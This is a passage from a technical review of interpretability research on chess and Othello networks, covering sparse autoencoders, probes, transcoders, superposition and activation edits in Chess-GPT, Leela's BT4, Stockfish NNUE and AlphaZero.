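An appendix to the same paper reports lower SAE scores for the chess board, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction. By either set of scores, the SAEs recovered much of the board but rarely had a separate entry for a single piece on a given square. Many entries instead represented combinations of pieces, such as a white pawn on e4 with a white knight on f3.

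Superposition is a poor explanation for the low coverage. 512 dimensions are more than enough to represent the Othello board, yet coverage for Othello is only slightly higher than for chess. The more likely cause is one that applies to both games, such as the SAE's tendency to combine several facts in one entry.

Some entries also match a property that isn't on the list. One was active for a knight on e2 when Black was about to move and for a knight on e7 when White was. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that it detects an enemy knight one square in front of the enemy's back row, although it looks polysemantic. Even a perfect dictionary could therefore score well below 1 on coverage, as Karvonen acknowledges in an essay on the benchmark, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*.

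The essay also applies both scores to the MLP activations in layer 6, with no SAE. Othello-GPT's neurons did surprisingly well, though the SAEs were better at reconstructing the board. This result agrees with the decision trees that Singh and colleagues fitted to neurons in the same network, and suggests that some neurons track individual board facts. But coverage uses only the best neuron for each property. With 128 facts about discs and 2,048 neurons, at least 1,920 neurons could be polysemantic without affecting coverage.

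### What the untrained network rules out

The dictionary has thousands of entries, so some would match a board property by chance. Others could match it because they track the text, for instance by recording how many moves the players have made. Entries from an SAE on an untrained network could match in the same two ways, so that SAE's low scores show that the trained networks' results depend on structure learned in training.

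Early in a game, most pieces are still on their starting squares, so the move number alone is enough to predict much of the board. Karvonen and colleagues therefore excluded pieces on their starting squares when they tested how well SAEs reconstruct the board. With those pieces included, an SAE on layer 1 of Chess-GPT scored 0.52, although that layer contains very little information about the board. Excluding them lowered the score to 0.01.

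For more strategic properties, the untrained network is sometimes almost as good as the trained one. The SAE columns below give the F1 score of the best single entry.

| Property | Trained: probe | Trained: SAE | Untrained: probe | Untrained: SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| En passant capture is legal | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Player has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
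| Player can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| Player has a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| A piece is pinned | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

The SAE's score of 0.96 for having a queen is unimpressive, because players tend to lose their queens as the game goes on, so an entry that tracks the move number does nearly as well. The score for en passant, a pawn capture that is legal only immediately after certain pawn moves, is much more impressive, because this property is rare and the untrained network is almost no help in detecting it. Rarity alone therefore doesn't prevent an SAE from finding a feature.

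After layer 6, linear probes could identify the squares the player can legally move to (F1 of 0.92) and those the opponent threatens (0.96). If each of these 128 facts, two per square, had its own dimension, they and the 432 coordinates of the factored board would take up 560 dimensions, more than the model's width of 512. This total is uncertain because probes can partly infer both sets of facts from where the pieces are. Still, it makes superposition more plausible in Chess-GPT than in Othello-GPT, where the known features fit easily.

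### Thirty entries for check

Even a perfect score doesn't show what an entry responds to. In *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT*, Kutasov and Steinberg spent five days studying 30 entries from one of the benchmark's dictionaries, all of which counted as excellent detectors of check. Many were specialised. One responded to attacks by a knight, another to a rook or queen attacking from the side, and two to a rook or queen attacking from above. This looks like feature splitting, so the number of entries for check is a bad guide to how many features the network has for it.

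Almost half of the dictionary's entries were strongly active in only one part of the game notation, such as after the full stop that follows a move number. Kutasov and Steinberg think several of the 30 check entries have no effect at the full stop before White's move, where the benchmark takes its measurements.

Setting all 30 entries to 30% of their maximum activity made the network more likely to predict "K", the letter that begins a king move, so at least some of them affect its output. However, chess notation marks check with a plus sign, and when Kutasov and Steinberg deleted it, the 30 entries almost never became active, even though the king was still under attack. The entries therefore depend on a character in the text, so the perfect score for check is not good evidence that the SAE found a feature computed from the board.

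The network does compute check from the board in some form. When a plus sign came next in the text, it predicted the sign about 97% of the time. Without the sign, the probability of a legal move fell from nearly 100% to about 60%, which Kutasov and Steinberg consider too high for a network whose moves did not depend on the attack. Some representation outside the 30 entries must help it respond.

The comparison with an untrained network couldn't reveal this shortcut. The probe on the untrained network scored zero for check even though the plus sign was in the network's input, probably because random weights don't carry the sign forward to the full stop in a form the probe can detect. A classifier that used only the last few characters of text would be a better control for check.

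### Editing the board with probes and SAEs

If an SAE isolates the features that a network uses, its entries should work well for editing the board. Davis and colleagues tested this on their own 12-layer network, which reads moves as pairs of squares instead of single characters. As in Karvonen's experiment, they removed the piece the network was about to move, then measured how much probability it gave to moves that were legal on the altered board.

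Subtracting a linear probe's direction raised the figure from 41.0% with no edit to 88.8%. Random vectors of the same length left the network's top choice unchanged 98.75% of the time, so the size of the edit can't explain its effect. Davis and colleagues also derived directions from SAEs in two ways, by training a probe on the dictionary entries and by comparing the entries' average activity with and without each piece. Neither method raised the figure much above 41%.

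They argue that the SAEs failed mainly because nothing in their training favours chess concepts, so the SAEs combine unrelated facts whenever that helps reconstruction. They consider the loss of information from sparsity less important, but the SAEs' settings suggest it mattered too. On average, only about 14 of the 12,288 entries were active at once, while a chess position often has more than 20 pieces. The constant offset can account for pieces that rarely move, but too few entries are active to cover the rest. Even probes trained on the entries identified at most 88% of squares correctly, compared with 95% for probes on the original activations.

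The linear probes were most accurate after layers 7 and 8, but edits worked best in layers 3 to 7. By the later layers, the network has probably already used the board to choose its move, so an accurate probe there can find a property that no longer affects the output.

### Why a property might be missing

For most piece-on-square facts, a linear probe succeeds and editing its direction works, but the SAE has no matching entry. The network therefore clearly represents these facts, and the SAE has failed to isolate them.

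How much an SAE misses depends partly on its design. Across Cao and colleagues' eight types of SAE for Othello-GPT, board reconstruction ranged from 0.464 to 0.938 with about 219 entries active at once. The network was the same throughout, so differences in superposition can't explain this range. By contrast, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports little difference between five types on Chess-GPT when at most 150 entries were active. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, doubling the dictionary to 8,192 entries improved both of their scores, even though the usual measures of reconstruction and sparsity didn't change.

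The results for pins and forks are harder to interpret because the linear probes also did badly on them. The network might not represent "a piece is pinned" at all. To avoid illegal moves, it only needs to rule out moves by the pinned piece, which it could do separately for each line of attack. It might also represent pins in a nonlinear form, or store many specific pins in superposition with so much interference that a linear probe can't read them. Karvonen and colleagues say that more experiments are needed to tell whether the representation exists. One approach would be to probe for specific pins, such as a bishop on b5 pinning a knight on c6, and edit any directions found.

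A more direct test of superposition is to change the network's width while keeping the games the same. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) did this with 8-layer chess transformers in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, measuring the coverage of individual neurons in layer 6. With the residual stream fixed at 512 dimensions, coverage rose as they increased the number of neurons per layer from 1,024 to 8,192, reaching 0.53 at the largest size. An SAE with 4,096 entries on the residual stream of a network with 2,048 neurons per layer scored 0.45. Making the neurons' activity sparser usually raised coverage, but the sparsest setting wasn't always the best.

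Yang and colleagues suggest that wider layers have less superposition because more features can have their own neurons. The results fit this explanation, but coverage uses the best neuron for each property, and a layer with 8,192 neurons has eight times as many candidates as one with 1,024. Measuring coverage in untrained networks of each width would show how much of the increase comes from having more candidates alone. Coverage also ignores what the remaining neurons do, so transcoders, which other researchers have applied to a stronger chess network, are better for studying what a whole layer computes.

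## Leela Chess Zero: a superhuman chess transformer

Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) is an open-source chess engine in which a neural network guides a search through possible moves. With search, it has beaten Stockfish in several tournaments. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied one of its networks, BT4, without the search. BT4 is a transformer with 15 layers, a residual stream of width 1,024 and about 191 million parameters. Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024) lists 1,536 neurons and 32 attention heads in each layer.

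BT4 plays well even when it chooses a move in a single pass, without search. It solved 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles and 70.7% of mate-in-five puzzles, and won all five games against a human rated above 2100. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports a rating of 2374 without search for a network with the same dimensions, on a scale anchored to another chess network rather than to human players. Lin and colleagues describe BT4 without search as grandmaster-level, so "superhuman" applies to the engine with search.

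### One vector for each square

Othello-GPT and Chess-GPT read a list of moves, so a single vector has to represent the whole board. BT4 receives the board directly and keeps a separate vector for each of the 64 squares. The same weights process every square's vector, and attention carries information between squares. Because each vector already belongs to a known square, BT4 needs only twelve features, such as "an enemy knight is here", to represent which piece stands where, while Chess-GPT may need 736.

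The board also fits within the residual stream's 1,024 dimensions. Each square's input is about 112 numbers, which cover its contents in the current and last seven positions, castling rights and a few similar facts. BT4 gives every square information about the rest of the board from the start, but even a full copy of the current board would add only 768 numbers (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares), for a total of about 880. If the residual stream uses superposition, the cause must be what BT4 computes about the position, such as attacks, pins and plans, and nobody has a complete list of those.

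The network is much narrower where each layer compresses all 64 vectors into one short vector to adapt its attention to the position. In the version that Lc0 describes, this vector has 256 numbers, which is fewer than the number of piece-on-square facts, so superposition is more likely there. Lin and colleagues' dictionaries don't break this vector down into features.

Lc0's developers found that widening the MLP layers from one to four times the width of the residual stream made their networks only slightly stronger. This is some evidence that BT4 isn't seriously short of neurons, because widening should have helped more if it were. But superposition might work well enough that extra neurons add little, and playing strength doesn't show what single neurons respond to. In Yang and colleagues' smaller chess transformers, wider layers did have neurons that matched board properties better.

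### Replacing MLP and attention layers

Lin and colleagues trained a transcoder for each MLP layer. It takes a square's vector x and computes

z = Top-K(W_E x + b_E),

where W_E and b_E are learned, and Top-K keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero. It then approximates the MLP layer's output as W_D z + b_D. Here z has 16,384 entries, of which 30 are active on each square.

Attention needs a different replacement. For each square, an attention head computes how much to read from every other square, then copies a weighted mixture of their information. One head can carry several unrelated kinds of information, and several heads can jointly carry one kind. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this attention superposition, by analogy with superposition in neurons, in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. In the language models they studied,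 about 25% of the units their method found were spread over several heads.

Their method replaces a layer's heads with thousands of simpler ones. Each simple head reads one number, vⱼ, from square j. Its activity on square i is

zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ,

where Aᵢⱼ is how much square i attends to square j. The head then writes along a single direction with strength zᵢ. If h7 gives d3 an attention of 0.9, and the head reads 2 from d3 and 0 everywhere else, its activity on h7 is 1.8, all of it from d3. Lin and colleagues replaced the 32 heads in each layer of BT4 with 16,384 of these, again with 30 active per square. They call both kinds of unit features.

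They trained the dictionaries on 800 million squares from games on the website Lichess. In every layer, the replacements explained more than 60% of the variance in the original output, and the average error was less than 30% of the output's average length. The fit was poorest for attention in the middle layers. A dictionary that misses up to 40% of the variance may miss some features. These figures measure each replacement separately, and errors could build up if all 30 ran together.

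### Chess players' ratings

Three chess players, rated above 2100, 2000 and 1000, scored neurons and features from 1 to 5 on how consistent their activations were and, separately, on how complex their patterns seemed. The players did not know which were neurons and which were features. To keep the test blind, they saw where an attention feature was active but not which squares it read from.

| Unit | Activation consistency | Complexity |
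|---|---|---|
| Transcoder feature | 4.15 | 2.25 |
| Attention feature | 3.73 | 2.54 |
| MLP neuron | 2.05 | 1.45 |

The large gap in consistency is good evidence that BT4's single neurons are hard to interpret and that a transcoder provides much clearer units to study. A narrow task and a strong network were therefore not enough to produce neurons that are easy to interpret. In Othello-GPT, however, short rules described almost half of the neurons in one layer, although that study used a different test.

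The ratings don't measure superposition, because neurons can be polysemantic without it. Sparsity may also account for part of the gap. The average transcoder feature is active on only about one square in 546, so few activations could contradict a pattern, whereas neurons aren't constrained to be so sparse. Rating a dictionary trained on a copy of BT4 with random weights would show how much of the score comes from the method.

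The complexity scores suggest that most of the features the players saw were fairly simple. The neurons' low score is harder to interpret, because a player who can't find a pattern can't judge how complex it is.

Three raters are also very few, especially when their playing strengths differ so much. Lin and colleagues report only average scores, not how many units were rated or how often the players agreed. Because they tested a single network, we can't tell from the ratings whether its neurons would be cleaner if it were wider or had trained on a narrower set of positions.

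### Checking features against rules

Lin and colleagues also wrote rules for 21 features and checked them by computer. Precision is the share of a feature's active squares that fit its rule. Recall is the share of rule-fitting squares on which the feature is active. The table gives eight examples, with layers numbered from 0 to 14.

| Where the feature should be active | Type and layer | Precision | Recall |
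|---|---|---|---|
| On an enemy knight | Transcoder, 0 | 100% | 100% |
| On an enemy piece that a pawn can capture | Transcoder, 6 | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| On a square the player's bishop can reach | Attention, 8 | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Where the network's preferred move ends | Transcoder, 14 | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| Where the network's preferred move starts | Transcoder, 14 | 88.0% | 1.7% |
| On squares of the same colour as the king's | Attention, 7 | 100% | 8.6% |
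| On a rook or queen about to be lost after a check | Transcoder, 3 | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| Where the enemy queen threatens mate | Transcoder, 1 | 67.0% | 10.0% |

Some rules fit almost perfectly, including a few that describe relations between pieces. The lower precision of the tactical features may partly come from weak activity on irrelevant squares, since Lin and colleagues counted a feature as active whenever it exceeded 10% of its maximum. But they chose these 21 features from 491,520, so the table shows that the dictionaries contain some clear features, not how common such features are.

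Other features remained uninterpretable, and the paper doesn't report what fraction they make up. Lin and colleagues suggest possible causes, including errors in the dictionaries, features that need more than one dimension, and people's limited understanding of the board. Language models also failed to label the features reliably, even when given the board and the active squares.

Another possible cause is that a square's vector holds information about something other than that square. The Lc0 team found that about half the heads in layer 12 of BT4 attend to b2, b4 and a3, which seem arbitrary, and suggested that the network may use these squares to store information about the whole position. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that a Leela network represents good future moves and that these representations affect which move it chooses. A feature could therefore be active on a seemingly unimportant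 square because a piece will move there later. Someone looking only at the current position could mistake either kind of feature for a polysemantic one.

### Why 16,384 is not the number of features

Lin and colleagues set the dictionary's size to 16 times the network's width and the number of active entries to 30 per square in every position. They chose both numbers, so neither is a measurement of BT4. Their training also included a term that discourages unused entries, so a full dictionary is partly a result of the method.

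Feature splitting can fill a dictionary of almost any size. Suppose a layer represents 14 independent yes-or-no facts about a square, each along its own direction. These facts need only 14 of the 1,024 dimensions, so there is no superposition. But they have 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible combinations, enough to fill a dictionary of 16,384 entries if each combination gets its own entry. This example is extreme, because 14 facts would fit within the 30 active entries without being combined. But when more than 30 facts are true of a square, training favors combining them, because one entry can replace several.

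The rules provide some evidence of splitting in BT4. The feature for the square where the preferred move starts has a recall of only 1.7%, so if all such squares were divided equally among features like this one, about 59 would be needed. Lin and colleagues attribute low recall to features being more specific than the rules, through either splitting or absorption, in which a specific feature covers some of the cases that a more general one should.

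The true number of features could also be higher than 16,384, because a dictionary that is too small merges features or leaves some out. Training dictionaries of several sizes would show whether the count levels off, as it did in Bereska and colleagues' artificial task. Lin and colleagues used only one size, so we can't tell from their results how many features BT4 has per dimension.

### Following a bishop's control of a square

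Lin and colleagues show how the features work together in a position where White can mate at once by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen. The mate depends on White's bishop on d3, which protects the queen on h7. BT4 gives the mating move a probability of 28.75%, lower than the 35.8% it gives a pawn capture on g7.

Three attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry information about the bishop from d3 to h7. When Lin and colleagues set the attention from d3 to h7 to zero in all three, the probability of the mating move fell by about a fifth, to 23.35%, so the network uses these links but doesn't depend on them completely.

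They then made a stronger edit, using the formula

h′ = h + αad,

where h is the original vector, a is the feature's activity, d is the direction it writes along and α sets the strength of the edit. With α = −1, the edit removes the feature's contribution. With α = −2, it replaces the contribution with an equal one in the opposite direction. Setting α to −2 for the bishop features lowered the mating move's probability to 0.7%.

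The second result shows that BT4 is very sensitive to these directions. It doesn't show that the three features normally provide almost all the support for the move, because reversing a contribution does more than remove it. The edit may also have pushed the activations outside their usual range. Random edits of the same length, like those Davis and colleagues used on their chess network, would help rule this out.

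Another edit in the same position gives clearer evidence that a feature matches a fact about the board. Removing White's pawn from g2 raises the probability of the mating move to 91.7%. Removing only the "own pawn" feature on g2, with the pawn still on the board, raises it to 90.6%. In Davis and colleagues' experiments, edits based on SAEs had almost no effect. However, this feature is in the first layer, where it may do little more than copy the input.

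Lin and colleagues think a pawn on g2 makes White's defence look stable, which biases BT4 towards cautious moves even when White has a mate in one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports a similar bias in a smaller Leela network. The solution to a puzzle sometimes appeared in the network's middle layers, but the late layers replaced it with a safer move. Steering the network away from safe play recovered 71.7% of these solutions. BT4's bias may therefore come from a learned preference rather than from interference between features.

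### What superposition across layers means

Lin and colleagues call the repeated bishop features an example of cross-layer superposition, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues explain in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). Each layer adds its output to the same residual stream, so two neighbouring layers can work almost like two halves of one wider layer. Each layer can then supply part of the value of a feature that takes only one step to compute. Studying either layer alone would show only part of the calculation, and removing one part might have little effect.

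The three bishop features write along similar directions. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, is 0.97 between the features in layers 7 and 8, and 0.82 and 0.84 between those two and the layer 1 feature. The average for random pairs is 0.17. This is good evidence that several layers add the same kind of information, so adding up the features in every layer's dictionary would count bishop control at least three times.

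Three copies of one feature along nearly the same direction are weaker evidence of superposition, because they are redundant, and redundancy can occur even in a network with plenty of dimensions for its features. To demonstrate superposition across layers, researchers would have to show that the layers together compute more features than they have dimensions.

Lindsey and colleagues also warn that a feature may appear in several layers because one layer produces it and a later one amplifies it. Removing the bishop feature in layer 1 and measuring the other two would help distinguish these explanations. If the later features lost most of their activity, they would probably be amplifying the first. If they stayed active, the layers would be computing bishop control separately.

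### Other chess networks

Monroe and colleagues found similar features in Maia-3, a transformer that predicts human moves. It also has one vector per square and a width of 1,024. They trained a transcoder with 8,192 features on two of its middle layers, and each feature could affect the output of more than one layer. The features are in arbitrary order, so they examined the first 20 in each layer to avoid picking only the clearest.

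They published descriptions for 38 of these 40 features. Six were "not interpretable" and a seventh was only partly interpretable. Many of the others matched familiar chess ideas, such as an enemy knight pinned by a bishop. This sample is more representative than Lin and colleagues' 21 rules, but it is small. Monroe and colleagues also based the descriptions on each feature's strongest activations, a method that can miss a second, weaker meaning.

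Some dictionary features still look polysemantic. One responds to either a rook in the corner or a possible move by a central pawn, and another to either queenside castling or a standoff between two pawns. Two of the 20 features sampled in one layer have almost the same description, a square that both sides' pawns control, which suggests feature splitting. If every feature in the dictionary had exactly one near-duplicate, a random sample of 20 would include a pair only about 2% of the time. Larger groups of near-duplicates are a more likely explanation, unless the labels are too coarse to show how these two features differ.

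Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, studied an older Leela network that is convolutional, meaning that each square repeatedly combines information from its neighbours. Poupart wanted to find features related to planning, so each training example paired a position with a later one from either a good or a bad line of play. The dictionary had two parts. Training pushed the "common" features, c, to be the same for both lines, and the "differentiating" features, d, to be active for only one. It did this by adding the penalty

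‖c⁺ − c⁻‖₁ + ‖d⁺ ⊙ d⁻‖₁,

where + and − mark the two lines, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values. If a differentiating feature has activity 2 in one line and 3 in the other, it adds 6 to the penalty. If it is active in only one line, it adds nothing.

Poupart found features that seemed to represent king safety and rook threats, but chose these examples by hand. The two parts of the dictionary didn't separate good play from bad very well. A classifier using all the features reached an F1 score of only 0.58, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. Some features responded mainly to one square, such as a1, and others to a single line of play, like entries in a lookup table. The dictionary had 2,048 entries for activations with 256 dimensions, but that size was chosen rather than discovered, as with BT4.

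Poupart also trained ordinary SAEs on four training checkpoints of a 10-layer Leela network. More features tended to be active at once in later layers, but fewer in stronger checkpoints. Poupart suggests that training may make features sharper. However, activation sizes also differed between checkpoints and layers, which can change how many entries an SAE uses even when the number of features stays the same.

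## Stockfish and AlphaZero: networks that evaluate positions

Stockfish, the engine that Chess-GPT played against, has a much smaller network than BT4. Stockfish examines millions of positions per second in its search, and its network gives each one a single score for how good it is for the player about to move. The design is called NNUE, short for "efficiently updatable neural network" with the letters reversed. Yu Nasu invented it in 2018 for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and the Stockfish team adopted it in version 12.

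Stockfish's network has to be fast, which explains its shape. According to cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine*, Stockfish evaluated about 50 million positions per second with its first network, compared with 40,000 for Leela. A network that fast has to be small, but this one has tens of thousands of inputs, so it seems a likely place to find superposition.

### From 41,024 inputs to one score

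The network's input encodes the board twice, once from each player's side. Each input combines the square of that player's king with the kind and square of one other piece. For example, one input represents the player's king on g1 and their knight on f3, and a different input represents the same knight with the king on h1. With 64 king squares, ten kinds of piece and 64 squares for the piece, there are 40,960 combinations. The original network had 41,024 inputs per side because 64 unused ones were left over from the shogi version.

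An input is 1 if it is true of the position and 0 if not. The first layer has a column of 256 learned weights for each input, and it adds the columns for the true inputs to a constant offset. At most 30 inputs are true for each side, one for every piece except the kings. The network then joins the two sides' sums into a list of 512 numbers and applies a nonlinear function that clips each number to a fixed range. Two layers of 32 neurons follow, and a final layer produces the score.

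Most moves change very few inputs. When a knight goes from g1 to f3, the engine subtracts the column for the knight on g1 and adds the column for f3. That takes 512 additions and subtractions per side, while adding up all 30 columns would take 7,680. Moving a king changes every input on that player's side, so the engine has to recompute that side's sum. The later layers can't use this shortcut, so they are small, with about 17,500 parameters compared with 10.5 million in the first layer.

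Later versions have fewer king-and-piece inputs and a wider first layer. Stockfish 14 had 45,056 inputs per side, counting the kings as pieces too, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210815-1005* (2021) records a change that halved this to 22,528 by mirroring the board so that the king is always on the same half. The table compares the original with the last design before Stockfish added other kinds of input. The layer sizes for that later design come from Stockfish's *nnue architecture* file.

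| | Original network | Last design with only king-and-piece inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs per side | 41,024 | 22,528 |
| Width of the first layer, per side | 256 | 3,072 |
| Later layers | 32, 32, 1 | 15, 32, 1 |
| Inputs per first-layer dimension | 160 | 7.3 |

Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025) records that Stockfish's developers added "threat inputs" in November 2025. These are pairs of pieces where one attacks the other's square. The current version, Stockfish 19 from September 2026, has fewer threat inputs but adds inputs for pairs of pawns. Its release notes don't give its layer sizes.

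### Why the input count doesn't show superposition

Some of the original inputs can never be true, because pawns can't stand on the first or last row and no piece can share a square with the king. That leaves 38,304 inputs for 256 neurons, so if every input affects the score, the average neuron has to respond to at least about 150 of them.

This resembles the toy networks, which also compressed many sparse inputs into a shorter vector. At most 0.08% of the possible inputs are true at once, so they are sparse enough to share dimensions easily. However, a king stands on only one square at a time, so inputs for different king squares are never true together and can share a neuron without interfering. For any given king square, only about 600 of the original design's inputs can be true, or 2.3 per neuron. The later design has 704 inputs for each king square and 3,072 dimensions, so each of those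 704 inputs could have its own dimension.

The training objectives also differ, since the toy networks had to rebuild every input, while Stockfish's network only has to predict a score. Suppose one neuron added up the usual piece values (1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen) and counted enemy pieces as negative. It would respond to every input but represent a single feature, the material balance. If one player had an extra queen and the other had an extra rook and knight, the neuron's value would be 1, the same as for an extra pawn. The network would have discarded the difference between the two positions, not stored it in superposition.

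*Feature set analysis for chess NNUE networks* (Lombardo, 2024) provides some evidence that the inputs are the wrong features to count. Lombardo trained small NNUE networks with 768 inputs, one for each kind of piece on each square, and varied the width of the first layer.

| Width of the first layer, per side | Validation loss | Relative Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.0035 | 86 |
| 512 | 0.0031 | 106 |
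| 1,024 | 0.0027 | 114 |
| 2,048 | 0.0024 | 104 |

The loss fell steadily as the layer widened, and the trend did not visibly change once the layer was wide enough to give each of the 768 inputs its own neuron. The extra width probably helped the network represent combinations of pieces. The ratings stopped improving because wider networks are slower, which leaves less time for search. An engine may therefore play best with a network narrower than the most accurate one, which is a reason to expect some compression even in a specialist network.

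Lombardo also looked at individual neurons and found that most first-layer weights followed the way pieces move. One neuron's weights for rooks, for example, picked out a square and the other squares in its row and column. The neuron may still not represent a single clear feature, because it also has weights for every other kind of piece, which the picture doesn't show and which could form an unrelated pattern. *Visualization of a NNUE*, a set of plots that a programmer named shawn posted online, has the same limitation. It shows the bishop weights of 1,024 neurons in one image and the weights for other pieces in separate images. Finding polysemantic neurons would require comparing all the patterns for each neuron and testing which positions activate it.

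### Looking for chess concepts in Stockfish

Before it had a neural network, Stockfish evaluated positions by adding up scores for concepts that programmers had defined, such as king safety and mobility. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, tested whether the network in Stockfish 14.1 represents the same concepts. They calculated each concept's value in 100,000 positions and trained linear probes to predict it, first from the network's inputs and then from its first layer.

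Every concept was easier to predict from the first layer than from the inputs. Accuracy rose more than fourfold for "winnable", which adjusts the score in endgames that are hard to win, but hardly changed for "space", the number of safe squares in the centre. Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that the network learns to represent these concepts. But a weighted sum of the inputs can't contain linear information that the inputs lack, so the improvement must come either from the clipping or from the first-layer probe having fewer weights to learn. There are at least 22,528 inputs, which is a lot to fit with 100,000 positions, so some of the increase may reflect the difficulty of training the input probe.

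A weighted sum of the old concepts explained less than half of the variation in the network's scores. The programmers' measure of king safety contributed less than a quarter as much to predicting the network's score as to predicting the old one. The network still seems to evaluate danger to the king, and to do so more realistically. In positions where the two methods disagreed about who was clearly ahead, Pálsson and Björnsson found that the network was better at recognising mating attacks, forks and pawns that could promote. It probably uses a different set of features from the programmers' list, and a probe for the old definition can't identify them.

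### How far probes can be trusted

Pálsson and Björnsson tested the probes themselves in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024). They first trained an autoencoder to compress a chess position from 768 numbers to 32 and rebuild it. The autoencoder got 99.73% of the numbers right, or about two errors per position. Always answering 0 would produce up to 32 errors, so the 32 compressed numbers contained most of the board.

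During training, a linear probe on the compressed layer got worse at detecting whether White had a queen, even though this remained easy to read from the rebuilt board. A small neural network probe did not have this problem. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a compressed layer lacks a concept. The experiment also shows how much a chess position can be compressed when a network is trained to rebuild it, but Stockfish is not trained to do this.

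Pálsson and Björnsson then checked whether accurate probes identify important concepts. They retrained Stockfish 15.1's network six times, each time leaving out all positions with one concept, and had each version play 9,000 games against the normal one. They also trained probes for the same concepts on the normal network's second layer.

| Concept left out of training | Fall in Elo rating |
|---|---|
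| Only one player has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one player has a pair of bishops | 21.7 |
| Only one player has a pair of rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one player has a pair of knights | 10.0 |
| Each player has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Exactly five pawns are on dark squares | 1.8 |

The probes were almost equally accurate for the bishop pair and the knight pair, but leaving the bishop pair out of training lowered the rating twice as much. Across all six concepts, a linear probe's accuracy had a correlation of 0.69 with the fall in rating. The best predictor, with a correlation of 0.92, was the drop in a neural network probe's accuracy when the concept was missing from training. Six concepts are too few for precise correlations, and removing positions may also remove other useful concepts that occur in them. Still, the bishop and knight pairs are a clear case where probe accuracy is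 a poor guide to how much a concept matters.

### Concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned chess by playing against itself. Its network scores positions and suggests moves. McGrath and colleagues studied it in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), using many of Stockfish's hand-written concepts. According to Pálsson and Björnsson's summary, the network represented many human concepts, with material balance appearing early in training and subtler ones later. McGrath and colleagues preferred linear probes because a more complex probe might learn a concept that the network doesn't represent.

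McGrath and colleagues also looked for structure without naming concepts in advance. AlphaZero's network has 256 numbers for each square, called channels. Their method, non-negative matrix factorisation, approximates these numbers as

a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a_K f_K,

where each f is a learned pattern across the channels and each a is how strongly that pattern is present on the square. None of the values can be negative, so patterns can only add to one another. Some of the patterns matched recognisable properties, such as the squares a player's pieces could move to, while others had no clear meaning.

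This method can't detect superposition, because it uses fewer patterns than there are channels. If a layer represented 1,000 features in 256 channels, the factorisation would merge many of them or leave them out. The sparse dictionaries that researchers trained on Leela's networks are larger than the layers they describe, so they could at least separate such features.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for concepts that people might not know. They compared the network's activations along its preferred line of play with those along worse lines, and looked for a direction that separated the two using as few channels as possible. They kept a concept only if another network could learn it from examples. Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions,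 and then did better on new puzzles.

Four players are a small sample, and practice alone may explain some of the improvement. But if the network represents useful concepts that grandmasters don't know, a count of its concepts based on familiar chess terms will be too low. Searching for a direction with few channels suggests which channels carry a concept, but it doesn't show what else those channels carry, which is also needed to study polysemanticity.

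### What a successful probe leaves unknown

You can't tell from an accurate probe how many concepts share a neuron. For example, suppose three networks each have a layer of two neurons with values between 0 and 1. The first two networks represent whether a fork or a promotion is possible, and the third also represents whether a pin is possible. The table gives the values of both neurons when at most one of the three is possible.

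| What is possible | Separate neurons | Mixed neurons | Superposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0 | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| Fork | 1, 0 | 0.5, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Promotion | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Pin | not represented | not represented | 1, 1 |

Each neuron in the first network is monosemantic. Both neurons in the second are polysemantic, but the network has no superposition. A linear probe can find forks by adding the neurons' values and subtracting 0.5. The third network represents three concepts in two dimensions. A probe can recognise a fork when the first value exceeds the second by more than 0.5, a promotion when the second exceeds the first by more than 0.5, and a pin when the values add up to more than 1.5.

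All these probes are perfect as long as the concepts never occur together. In the third network, a fork and a promotion together would look like a pin. But if each concept occurs independently in 1% of positions, two or more occur in only about 0.03%, so each probe would be right more than 99.9% of the time. Probe accuracy would be nearly the same for all three networks, even though only the first has monosemantic neurons and only the third has superposition.

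None of these studies of Stockfish and AlphaZero measures superposition. Stockfish offers an unusually direct way to start, because its weights are public and each input's direction in the first layer is its column of weights. Researchers could calculate exactly how much the columns for one king square overlap, without training a probe or an SAE. They would still need to find out which overlaps mix unrelated features and which, as in the material example, occur because the inputs affect the score in the same way.

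## Protein language models: a specialist outside games

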